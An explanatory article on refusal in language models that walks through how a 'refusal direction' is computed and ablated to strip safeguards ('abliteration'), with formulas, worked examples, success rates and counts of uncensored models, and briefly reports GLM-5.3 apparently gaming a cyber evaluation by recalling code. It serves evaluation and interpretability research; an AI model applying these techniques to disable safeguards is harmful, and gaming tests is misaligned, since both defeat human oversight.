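# Refusal and capability in language models: what activation steering shows and how evaluations score it

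## Why a refusal does not show what a model knows

A chat model refuses when it declines a request that it treats as harmful. Developers train models to refuse, and safety evaluators count how often they do. A model's capability is what it can do, or correctly state, when nothing restrains it. A model trained on a great deal of virology may decline a question about a pathogen, and so may a model trained on very little. The two will often use the same words, so the refusal alone does not show which model gave it.

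Since 2024, researchers have had a fairly direct way to suppress refusal. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs. In many chat models, one direction in that state, called the refusal direction, has a large effect on whether the model declines. When researchers remove it, the model attempts most of the requests it used to refuse. Some of its answers are correct, some are wrong and some are made up, so evaluators still have to work out what the model was capable of before the change.

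### How a model learns facts, and then learns to decline

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and computer code. At each position, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody labels facts in the text, but a model predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook better if its weights encode some chemistry. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining.

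A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it sample conversations in which the reply follows the instruction, then have people or other models compare pairs of replies, and adjust the weights to favour the preferred ones. The model learns to refuse at this stage, because for some requests the sample or preferred reply is a polite refusal. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes large workforces that teach models when and how to decline. It also notes that some harmful requests still get through and that users complain about models refusing innocent ones.

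This second stage need not erase the knowledge the model gained in the first. It rewards the model for declining a certain kind of prompt. The model can meet that goal completely if its weights change so that it recognises such prompts and is likely to begin its reply with "I can't". No training example penalises it for still holding the facts. Erasing them would also remove knowledge the developer wants to keep, since weapons questions and vaccine questions draw on largely the same microbiology.

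Post-training can be shallow. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the Texas lab Nous Research trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B further on about 52.8 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with any pretraining run. Propaganda-like answers fell from 22% to 1% on the lab's evaluation, and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. The lab concluded that Alibaba had applied the bias late and thinly. However, this case concerns political censorship, and refusals of dangerous requests could be more deeply trained in.

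Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training data. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its open GPT-OSS models. A model trained this way may also refuse dangerous requests, but it may lack much of the knowledge needed to answer them.

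### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that researchers often use, has 32 layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

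At each token position there is one running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for its value at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

$a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on position $t$ alone. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

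Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what an earlier layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it. The same vector can therefore represent both the danger of a request and the relevant chemistry, along different directions. Experimenters can also add or subtract their own vectors without retraining the model. Because each new token depends on the ones before it, a reply that opens with "I can't" will usually continue as a refusal, whatever else the stream contains.

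### Willing or unwilling, knowing or not

"Knowing" here is shorthand for being able to produce the right answer, by recall or by skill. Crossing it with willingness gives four cases.

| | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | A correct and specific answer | A fabrication (fluent, specific and made up), or an abstention ("I don't know") |
| Unwilling | A refusal | A refusal, quite possibly in the same words |

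The bottom row shows why an evaluator can learn so little from a refusal. The top right cell causes at least as much trouble, because a good fabrication looks like a correct answer and a reader needs the real answer to catch it. Abstention is easier to spot but can be mistaken for refusal, because "I can't give you that figure" could be either.

A model can agree to a task and still be unable to complete it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the testing company Irregular ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai), through 13 simulated cyberattacks. The model refused none of them, but it completed only three at least once and never completed the other ten.

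A model's willingness to help can change while its knowledge stays the same. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests in a chat test. It never refused in a second test of ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, without the malicious framing. On the full benchmark those tasks came from, it earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. How often the model refused in either test did not indicate how well it would score.

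The bottom left cell, unwilling but knowing, is harder to demonstrate because the model has to show its knowledge somehow. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The researchers removed the answer options, reworded the questions where necessary, and put each one to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B eight times, counting refusals by phrases such as "I cannot". Then they restored the options and recorded which token each model ranked first. With letters to choose from, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had declined in most of its ten open-ended runs. The models were about as accurate on the often-refused questions as on the never-refused ones, and refusing a question did not correlate significantly with getting it right.

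Accuracy did not drop on the refused questions, which suggests that ignorance did not cause the refusals. But choosing one of four options is much easier than writing out the answer, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time and the options themselves can give the answer away. The experiment therefore shows that the model knows something about the refused questions, but not how much of that knowledge would appear in a full reply.

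### What each score can tell apart

A refusal rate only distinguishes between the rows of the table. Even that distinction is imprecise when a program counts refusals by matching phrases, because an abstention that begins "I can't" also counts as a refusal.

When open-ended questions are scored for accuracy, a model gets credit only if it knows the answer and gives it. Refusing and not knowing both score zero, so a model that refuses half the questions and gets the rest right scores the same as one that attempts them all and knows half. Multiple choice mostly prevents refusal, so accuracy there reflects whether the model knows the answer and is barely affected by its tendency to refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores chiefly measure knowledge and should not count as evidence that a model's safety training works.

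Correct answers can also mislead. In a separate test, according to Help Net Security, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular's reviewers examined. The score was therefore partly a measure of recall, although it was meant to measure skill at finding flaws.

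Harmfulness scores depend on the grader, which may be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. Refusals score low and specific, on-topic answers score high, so the scores distinguish refusals from answers well enough. They distinguish correct answers from fabricated ones only if the grader checks facts, and many graders do not. CAISI states that its biology safeguards test covers "compliance and detail, not accuracy". Its cyber test counts how many request-relevant keywords an answer contains, because a model may respond to a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusal) without giving any useful information. This improves on counting refusals, and it showed that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but a detailed fabrication would still pass.

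The same caution applies to large swings in safety scores. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* reports on a benchmark from the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which put more than 200 terrorism-related requests to 134 models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, and a version with its refusal removed scored 3. Removing refusal gives the model no new facts, so the 94-point drop mostly reflects a change in what the model will attempt. The drop does not show how much of what the modified model wrote would have worked.

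### Operational uplift

Suppose the answer is correct. It may still make no difference to the person who asked. Operational uplift is the gain in a person's real ability to carry out a task, compared with what they could do using the other resources they have. For a task with a clear end point one can write it as a difference of two probabilities:

$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{model} + \text{other resources}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{other resources})$$

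Uplift depends heavily on the other resources a person has, including search engines, textbooks, colleagues and the models they could already use. It therefore varies between people and shrinks as these alternatives improve. It can also be negative, for example if someone trusts a fabricated answer and wastes a month on it.

The Irish Times describes a test in which a Llama model with its guardrails removed responded to a question about the lethal dose of a well-known poison, a topic the original model would not discuss. The response shows that the modified model complied, but assessing its capability would require checking whether the figure was right. Even a right answer would add almost nothing to what a person could find in a library, since toxicology references print such figures.

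### The test sets

Several question sets recur in this field. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They measure dangerous knowledge indirectly, leaving out the most dangerous details. MMLU tests general knowledge with about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Researchers use it to check whether editing a model has damaged what it knows. TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which people commonly hold false beliefs, so a model that repeats popular errors scores badly.

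The other two collections measure whether a model will comply with harmful requests. HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text-only, along with a classifier that judges whether a reply carries out the request. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The harmless requests are used to identify models that refuse too much.

### Models without refusal, in circulation

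Anyone can download and edit the weights of an open-weight model. Hobbyists call the removal of refusal from the weights "abliteration". WXXI News reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026. That figure also includes models tagged "uncensored", so the additional few hundred may reflect the broader definition rather than growth.

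Broader counts are much higher. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers every method of removing guardrails and found 12,360 repositories by early March 2026, but 8,164 of those were compressed copies and only 3,471 were original models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted 11,598 uncensored models using another method. Because the methods differ, these totals don't show a trend. 10a Labs' monthly rate is better evidence of growth because it was measured consistently. It rose from about 89 new originals a month before an automated removal tool came out in late 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. Altered versions of a new model now appear in under three days on average, compared with more than 24 days in 2024, according to the Tech Against Terrorism figures in ENTER.CO.

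Models' underlying abilities are improving. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) assessed GLM-5.3's abilities and safeguards separately. They found that its abilities were strong and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the model could still do most of its normal tasks after the researchers weakened its refusals. Stokel-Walker notes that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once refusal was removed, while GLM-5.3's success rate at building exploits for known browser flaws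 was 12%.

Developers and governments use capability tests to decide which models are safe to release, and confusing willingness with knowledge can distort those decisions in either direction. An evaluator who scores confident nonsense as dangerous help will overestimate a model's capability. One who treats a refusal as ignorance may underestimate it, which is harder to correct if the model's weights are then released. The Irish Times cites a person close to Meta as saying that the company assesses its open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. If a model passed such an assessment only because it refused the test questions, its weights would become public, and a version that no longer refused would probably appear within a week.

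## How a refusal direction is found, added and removed

Abliteration grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024), which found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing this direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The mathematics consists of two averages, a subtraction and a projection, and an example with three numbers is enough to follow it.

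### Earlier steering work

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the steering of language models back to a 2020 system, the Plug-and-Play Language Model, which used a separate classifier to nudge the model's activations towards text with a chosen attribute. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues dropped the classifier and ran a new search for each steering vector, using gradient descent, a process of repeated small adjustments.

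Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, doesn't require a search. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. When they added a vector for weddings at the most effective layer of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the share of completions with wedding-related words rose from about 2% to more than 90%.

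"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, so the difference between a single pair of prompts includes unrelated features. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with opposite answers, so that the topic cancelled out. Refusal was one of the seven behaviours they tested, and steering had a moderate effect on it. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Larger multiples of the vector made the model's free text worse.

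In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a broader programme for reading concepts from activations and then controlling them. From 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, they derived a direction that classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Under one kind of automated jailbreak, adding this direction raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 16% to 81%, while the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

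Steering vectors that work on some inputs can fail or even have the opposite effect on others, according to a survey of earlier work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on steering strength. For refusal, however, Arditi and colleagues found an effect that held across 13 models from several developers.

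### Two averages and a difference

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They ran each through the model and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. Writing $h(p)$ for the activation on prompt $p$ at one layer and one token position, the refusal direction is

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h(p)$$

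with $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ defined in the same way. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one prompt. A request about malware and a request about forgery push the stream in different directions because of their topics, and over 128 prompts those pushes tend to cancel. Whatever the harmful prompts share, and the harmless ones lack, survives the subtraction. That includes harmfulness, and it also includes the model's preparation to decline, since the model was about to decline most of the harmful prompts. Any accidental difference between the two sets, for instance in tone or length, would survive as well.

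Each layer and token position gives a slightly different $r$. The researchers tested these candidates on a small separate set of prompts. For each model, they kept one that suppressed refusal when removed, caused it when added, and had little effect on replies to harmless prompts. They describe their result as an existence proof and acknowledge that there may be better ways to find such a direction.

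Training a classifier to tell the two groups apart also gives a direction, but it can be the wrong one, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose that true and false statements differ along one direction but also vary along another, unrelated one that is not at right angles to it. A classifier can separate the groups better by tilting away from the unrelated variation, but its direction then no longer matches the one along which the model represents truth. The difference in means does not tilt in this way. Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as a trained classifier and more effective at changing what the model wrote.

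There are also theoretical reasons to use the difference between two groups' average activations. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that adding this difference is the best affine edit for moving one group's average onto the other's while changing the activations as little as possible (in the least-squares sense). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues that the same direction is the safest choice when nobody knows exactly how later layers use the concept, because it has the best worst-case effect.

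### Adding and removing

To cause refusal, the researchers add the vector to the activation $x$:

$$x' = x + r$$

To suppress it, they first scale the vector to length one, $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$, and then subtract whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^\top x)$$

The term $\hat r^\top x$ is the component of the activation $x$ along $\hat r$, a single number found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. The second edit, directional ablation, subtracts this component from each activation, leaving a component of zero along $\hat r$. The size of the change therefore varies between activations, whereas addition moves them all by the same amount, however strongly the prompt already triggers refusal.

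Arditi and colleagues add $r$ only at the layer it came from. They ablate the component along $\hat r$ at every layer and token position, because the residual stream is a running sum and a later layer could otherwise add the component back. Building the same projection into the weights is mathematically equivalent and prevents any layer from writing along $\hat r$. This produces an ordinary model file that runs without any intervention, which is why people can share abliterated models like any others.

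Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of thousands. The average activation is $(4, 5, 1)$ on harmful instructions and $(1, 1, 1)$ on harmless ones, so

$$r = (4,5,1) - (1,1,1) = (3,4,0)$$

The length of $r$ is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, and dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The third entry is the same in both averages, so neither edit changes it. Ablation preserves information about chemistry or grammar to the extent that the model stores it in directions at right angles to $r$, such as the third axis here.

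Now take a new prompt whose activation is $(2, 3, 1)$. Its component along $\hat r$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$. Ablation subtracts $3.6 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.16, 2.88, 0)$ and leaves

$$(2,3,1) - (2.16, 2.88, 0) = (-0.16,\ 0.12,\ 1)$$

which has no component along $\hat r$ at all. Adding $r$ would instead have produced $(5, 7, 1)$, with a component of 8.6.

The average for harmful prompts has a component of 6.4 along the refusal direction, and the average for harmless prompts has a component of 1.4. Ablation turns both averages into $(0.16, -0.12, 1)$, which erases the difference between them. EleutherAI's work on a method called LEACE shows that, in general, neutralising the difference-in-means direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear classifier could use to tell two groups apart. After ablation, a later layer that computes a linear function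 of the stream at that point can therefore no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, although a non-linear layer might. *MidSteer* (2026) treats standard erasure by steering as a special case of LEACE.

### What happened in thirteen models

The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested removal on 100 harmful instructions and addition on 100 harmless ones. They scored the replies to the harmful instructions with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that labelled the content as safe or unsafe. They used the second score to check the first, because a reply can contain no typical refusal phrase and still be harmless.

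Llama 3 8B normally refused 95% of the harmful instructions, but only 1% after ablation of the refusal direction. Ablation left most general abilities nearly unchanged, as measured by MMLU, though TruthfulQA scores fell. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions that they had previously answered.

The researchers then ran models with the projection built into their weights on 159 requests from HarmBench. By the HarmBench classifier's count, the edited Qwen 7B carried out 126 of them (79.2%). For Llama 2 7B, the result depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation. The edited model carried out 22.6% of the requests with Meta's default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

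The edited weights were the same in both runs, so the direction cannot be the only thing that decides whether Llama 2 declines. Meta's default prompt instructs the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content, whereas Qwen's does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant. A model that has lost its trained habit of refusing can still follow an instruction to refuse, which probably explains most of the difference. Evaluators who report one success rate for a refusal-ablated model should therefore also report the system prompt, which here accounts for a gap of 57 percentage points.

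Nobody compared the 126 successful Qwen replies with reference answers, so the 79.2% says little about how many of them were right.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Researchers often describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, using the terms more loosely than in logic. It is necessary in that removing it stops the model from refusing most harmful prompts, and sufficient in that adding it makes the model refuse most harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a direction could separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly without affecting what the model writes. Arditi and colleagues showed that this direction does affect the model's output by editing it and observing the change in behaviour.

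The direction is not strictly necessary for refusal, because Llama 2 with its default system prompt often refuses even after the direction is removed. Adding the direction is sufficient only when the vector has a particular size and is added at a particular layer, and only because the rest of the network turns the altered residual stream into a refusal.

The experiments also don't show that the direction is the only one with these effects. If several directions contribute to a refusal, removing any one of them might be enough to prevent it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues derived a vector for happiness and added it to Llama 2 13B Chat, whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. This doesn't show that the model stores its refusals as unhappiness, since an edit can change a behaviour by acting on something upstream of it or by disturbing a process it depends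 on. Later work, such as *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), has found several directions that each control refusal within one model.

### Zero is not the harmless value

In the worked example, ablation set the prompt's component along $\hat r$ to zero. The average harmless prompt has a component of 1.4, so ablation moves activations past the harmless level. It also changes harmless prompts, shifting their average activation from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0.16,-0.12,1)$.

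Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, built a correction on this point. A linear function of the activation has to be zero at the origin, the point where every entry is zero. An affine function is a linear one plus a constant, so its zero can lie anywhere. Marshall and colleagues argue that there is nothing special about the origin, because typical activations are often far from it and the usual level of a behaviour in a network is seldom "none". Their edit removes the component along $r$, puts back the amount found in the average harmless prompt, and then adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of $r$:

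$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^\top x) + \hat r(\hat r^\top \mu_{\text{harmless}}) + \alpha r$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives every activation the same component along $\hat r$ as the harmless average, and $\alpha = 1$ gives it the harmful average's component. For the prompt at $(2,3,1)$, ablation leaves $(-0.16, 0.12, 1)$, and adding back $1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.84, 1.12, 0)$ gives $(0.68, 1.24, 1)$.

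| Starting activation | Component along $\hat r$ | Add $r$ | Ablate | Affine edit, $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless average (1, 1, 1) | 1.4 | (4, 5, 1) | (0.16, −0.12, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| New prompt (2, 3, 1) | 3.6 | (5, 7, 1) | (−0.16, 0.12, 1) | (0.68, 1.24, 1) |
| Harmful average (4, 5, 1) | 6.4 | (7, 9, 1) | (0.16, −0.12, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Of the three edits, only the affine one leaves the harmless average unchanged. Subtracting $r$ moves the harmful average onto the harmless one, but it also moves the harmless average to $(-2, -3, 1)$, with a component of −3.6 along the refusal direction. Ordinary prompts rarely produce activations there. Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction and ablation both suppressed refusal, but subtraction did more damage to the model's predictions on harmless text.

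The missing constant matters more when it is larger. In the example, 1.4 is small compared with the gap of 5 between the averages, so ablation overshoots only slightly. If the two components had been 50 and 55, ablation would have moved every activation by about ten times the difference it was meant to erase. Marshall and colleagues saw something similar in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network (one that carries a running state from token to token instead of looking back over the whole text). Plain ablation made the model produce strings of meaningless characters, and the affine edit restored coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

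They tested the affine edit on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, and had a language model judge whether each reply was a refusal. They also wanted predictable control. With plain addition, setting the multiple of $r$ to zero leaves Llama 3 8B unchanged, so it still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. With the affine edit, the model mostly answers when $\alpha$ is near zero and refuses when it is near one, whatever the prompt. The control was imperfect, and some of the ten models resisted every form of steering. LEACE, a more thorough way to erase a concept, did not help in preliminary tests and often made the results worse.

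The origin also causes problems in ordinary transformers. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) tested edits to only the last layer of eight models. Plain ablation barely reduced refusal in some and ruined the text of another, while the affine correction changed many harmless answers in the models where the problem was worst. A badly placed edit can mislead anyone measuring capability, because a phrase-matching program will record that a model writing gibberish has stopped refusing, but the gibberish gives no information about the model's knowledge.

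### What the direction stands for

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the vector. Arditi and colleagues say they do not know what the vector means inside the model. It may represent harm, danger, or something without a simple name.

The method compares harmful instructions with harmless ones, and in a chat model harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together, so the direction it finds could represent either "this request is dangerous" or "decline". Ablating the first should make the model treat the request as safe, while ablating the second should leave its recognition of danger intact. The model will comply in both cases, so the refusal rate cannot show which one the direction represents.

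The groups can also be chosen by the model's behaviour rather than by labels attached to the requests. For the experiments on hazardous-knowledge questions described earlier, Epifantsev and colleagues extracted a direction from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B by comparing prompts that drew a refusal with prompts that did not. A direction found this way should be closer to refusal itself, but it may still partly reflect harmfulness, because the prompts a model refuses will still be more harmful on average than the ones it answers.

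Two other findings suggest that harm and refusal are at least partly distinct. Zou and colleagues tested their harmfulness direction on prompts that had been altered to get past Vicuna's safety training. It still separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy, even when the model complied, so the model's activations represented the harm without producing a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that their direction already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to chat or refuse. Post-training may therefore have linked refusal to an existing representation of harm.

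Refusal training seems to leave its own mark as well. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asks why refusals on so many subjects should depend on so few directions, and points to the monotony of the training examples, many of which open with the same words. The argument starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a training step adjusts the activation. At the last layer, when the model is learning to begin its reply with token $k$, the gradient is

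$$g = -w_k + Wp$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the model's output stage associates with that token, and $Wp$ is the average of all such vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. A training step moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards $w_k$. If every refusal opens with the same token, every example pulls towards the same vector, whether the request concerned malware or forgery.

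Labunets measures the spread of these pulls by their stable rank, roughly the number of directions that account for much of the variation. For the target tokens alone, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 10 if ten openings are equally frequent. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, when refusals had more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal.

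These training pulls only partly matched the final refusal direction, so the representation of harm that Arditi and colleagues found in base models could also contribute to it. The direction may well combine that older signal of danger with a newer push towards "I'm sorry". However, Labunets studied one model with a billion parameters, and larger models with longer post-training could have learned to refuse differently.

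## Whether refusal is one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Later researchers have challenged that conclusion. Some found regions of directions that control refusal, some found that models represent harm separately from refusal, and some found different directions for different kinds of refusal. Most of them accept that editing one direction can change refusal a great deal, but dispute whether this shows that refusal has only one mechanism.

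### Cones of directions

The difference in means gives one direction per layer and token position, so it can't show how many other directions would also control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for such directions. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely as more of the direction is added, and that, when ablated, make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

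They then searched for cones, regions in which every vector has both properties. A cone of dimension $N$ contains every blend of $N$ basis vectors, all at right angles to one another, with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. It excludes negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction reduces refusal.

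The researchers drew 256 vectors from each cone and measured how well ablating each one suppressed refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest vectors became less effective as the dimension rose, most quickly in small models. Larger models may support larger cones because their residual streams have more dimensions, with 5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

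Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because the layers after an edit are non-linear. Wollschläger and colleagues found a pair for which ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer they examine,

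$$\cos(x, \lambda) = \cos(x_{\text{ablate } \mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x, \mu) = \cos(x_{\text{ablate } \lambda}, \mu)$$

Several directions came close to meeting this condition and suppressed refusal significantly more than random vectors, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

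These additive effects are the best evidence for more than one mechanism. However, the researchers optimized every direction to produce the same target answers, which they had generated by steering with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

In some larger models, ablating one direction reduces refusal very little. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared several ways of finding refusal directions in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests for which a grader judged that the model had agreed and provided harmful information.

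| Model | Unedited | Difference in means, one direction | Winninger's method, one direction | Winninger's method, five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 19% |

Winninger's extra directions were not interchangeable with the first, and ablation was much less effective when the first was left out. In the 8B model, adding the second direction to harmless prompts caused some refusals but soon turned the text into nonsense, and adding any of the remaining three caused almost no refusals. A direction that helps suppress refusal when ablated therefore does not always cause refusal when added, whereas adding any vector from one of Wollschläger and colleagues' cones should cause it.

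The low figures for one direction may also depend on how Winninger ran the models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) switched off the written reasoning in Qwen3 8B and subtracted a single difference-in-means vector. The model then answered 83% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests without refusing. But they also used a different edit, different requests and a looser definition of success than Winninger, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

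### Recognising harm and declining

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate the harmfulness of a request from the model's preparation to refuse it. In a chat model, a few formatting markers come between the user's instruction and the reply. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last marker in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

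To distinguish harm from refusal, one study examined harmful instructions that the models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped mainly by harm, so accepted harmful instructions resembled other harmful ones. At the last chat-template marker after the instruction, activations grouped mainly by the model's response, so accepted harmful instructions resembled accepted harmless ones. The markers also affected behaviour. Llama 3 8B refused 96% of a set of harmful instructions with the markers present and 59% without them.

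The difference in means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. When each direction was added to harmless instructions at its best layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

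Since both directions can cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have different effects. After each instruction, they asked the model to say whether the request could cause harm, answering "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

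The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is also the more refusal-like word. A vector that promotes refusing words would keep the answer at "No", even if it also made the request seem more dangerous. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions tended to produce "Certainly", which is consistent with an effect on wording. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results with other versions of the question, but in every version the answer that indicates harm is an agreeing word.

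They also trained the models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but their representations of harm and refusal hardly changed. The training may mainly have altered how later layers use these representations.

These findings are compatible with a single refusal direction. The original method reads activations after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. If recognising harm normally triggers that signal, ablating the signal will suppress refusal even though the model still recognises the harm.

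### Eleven kinds of refusal

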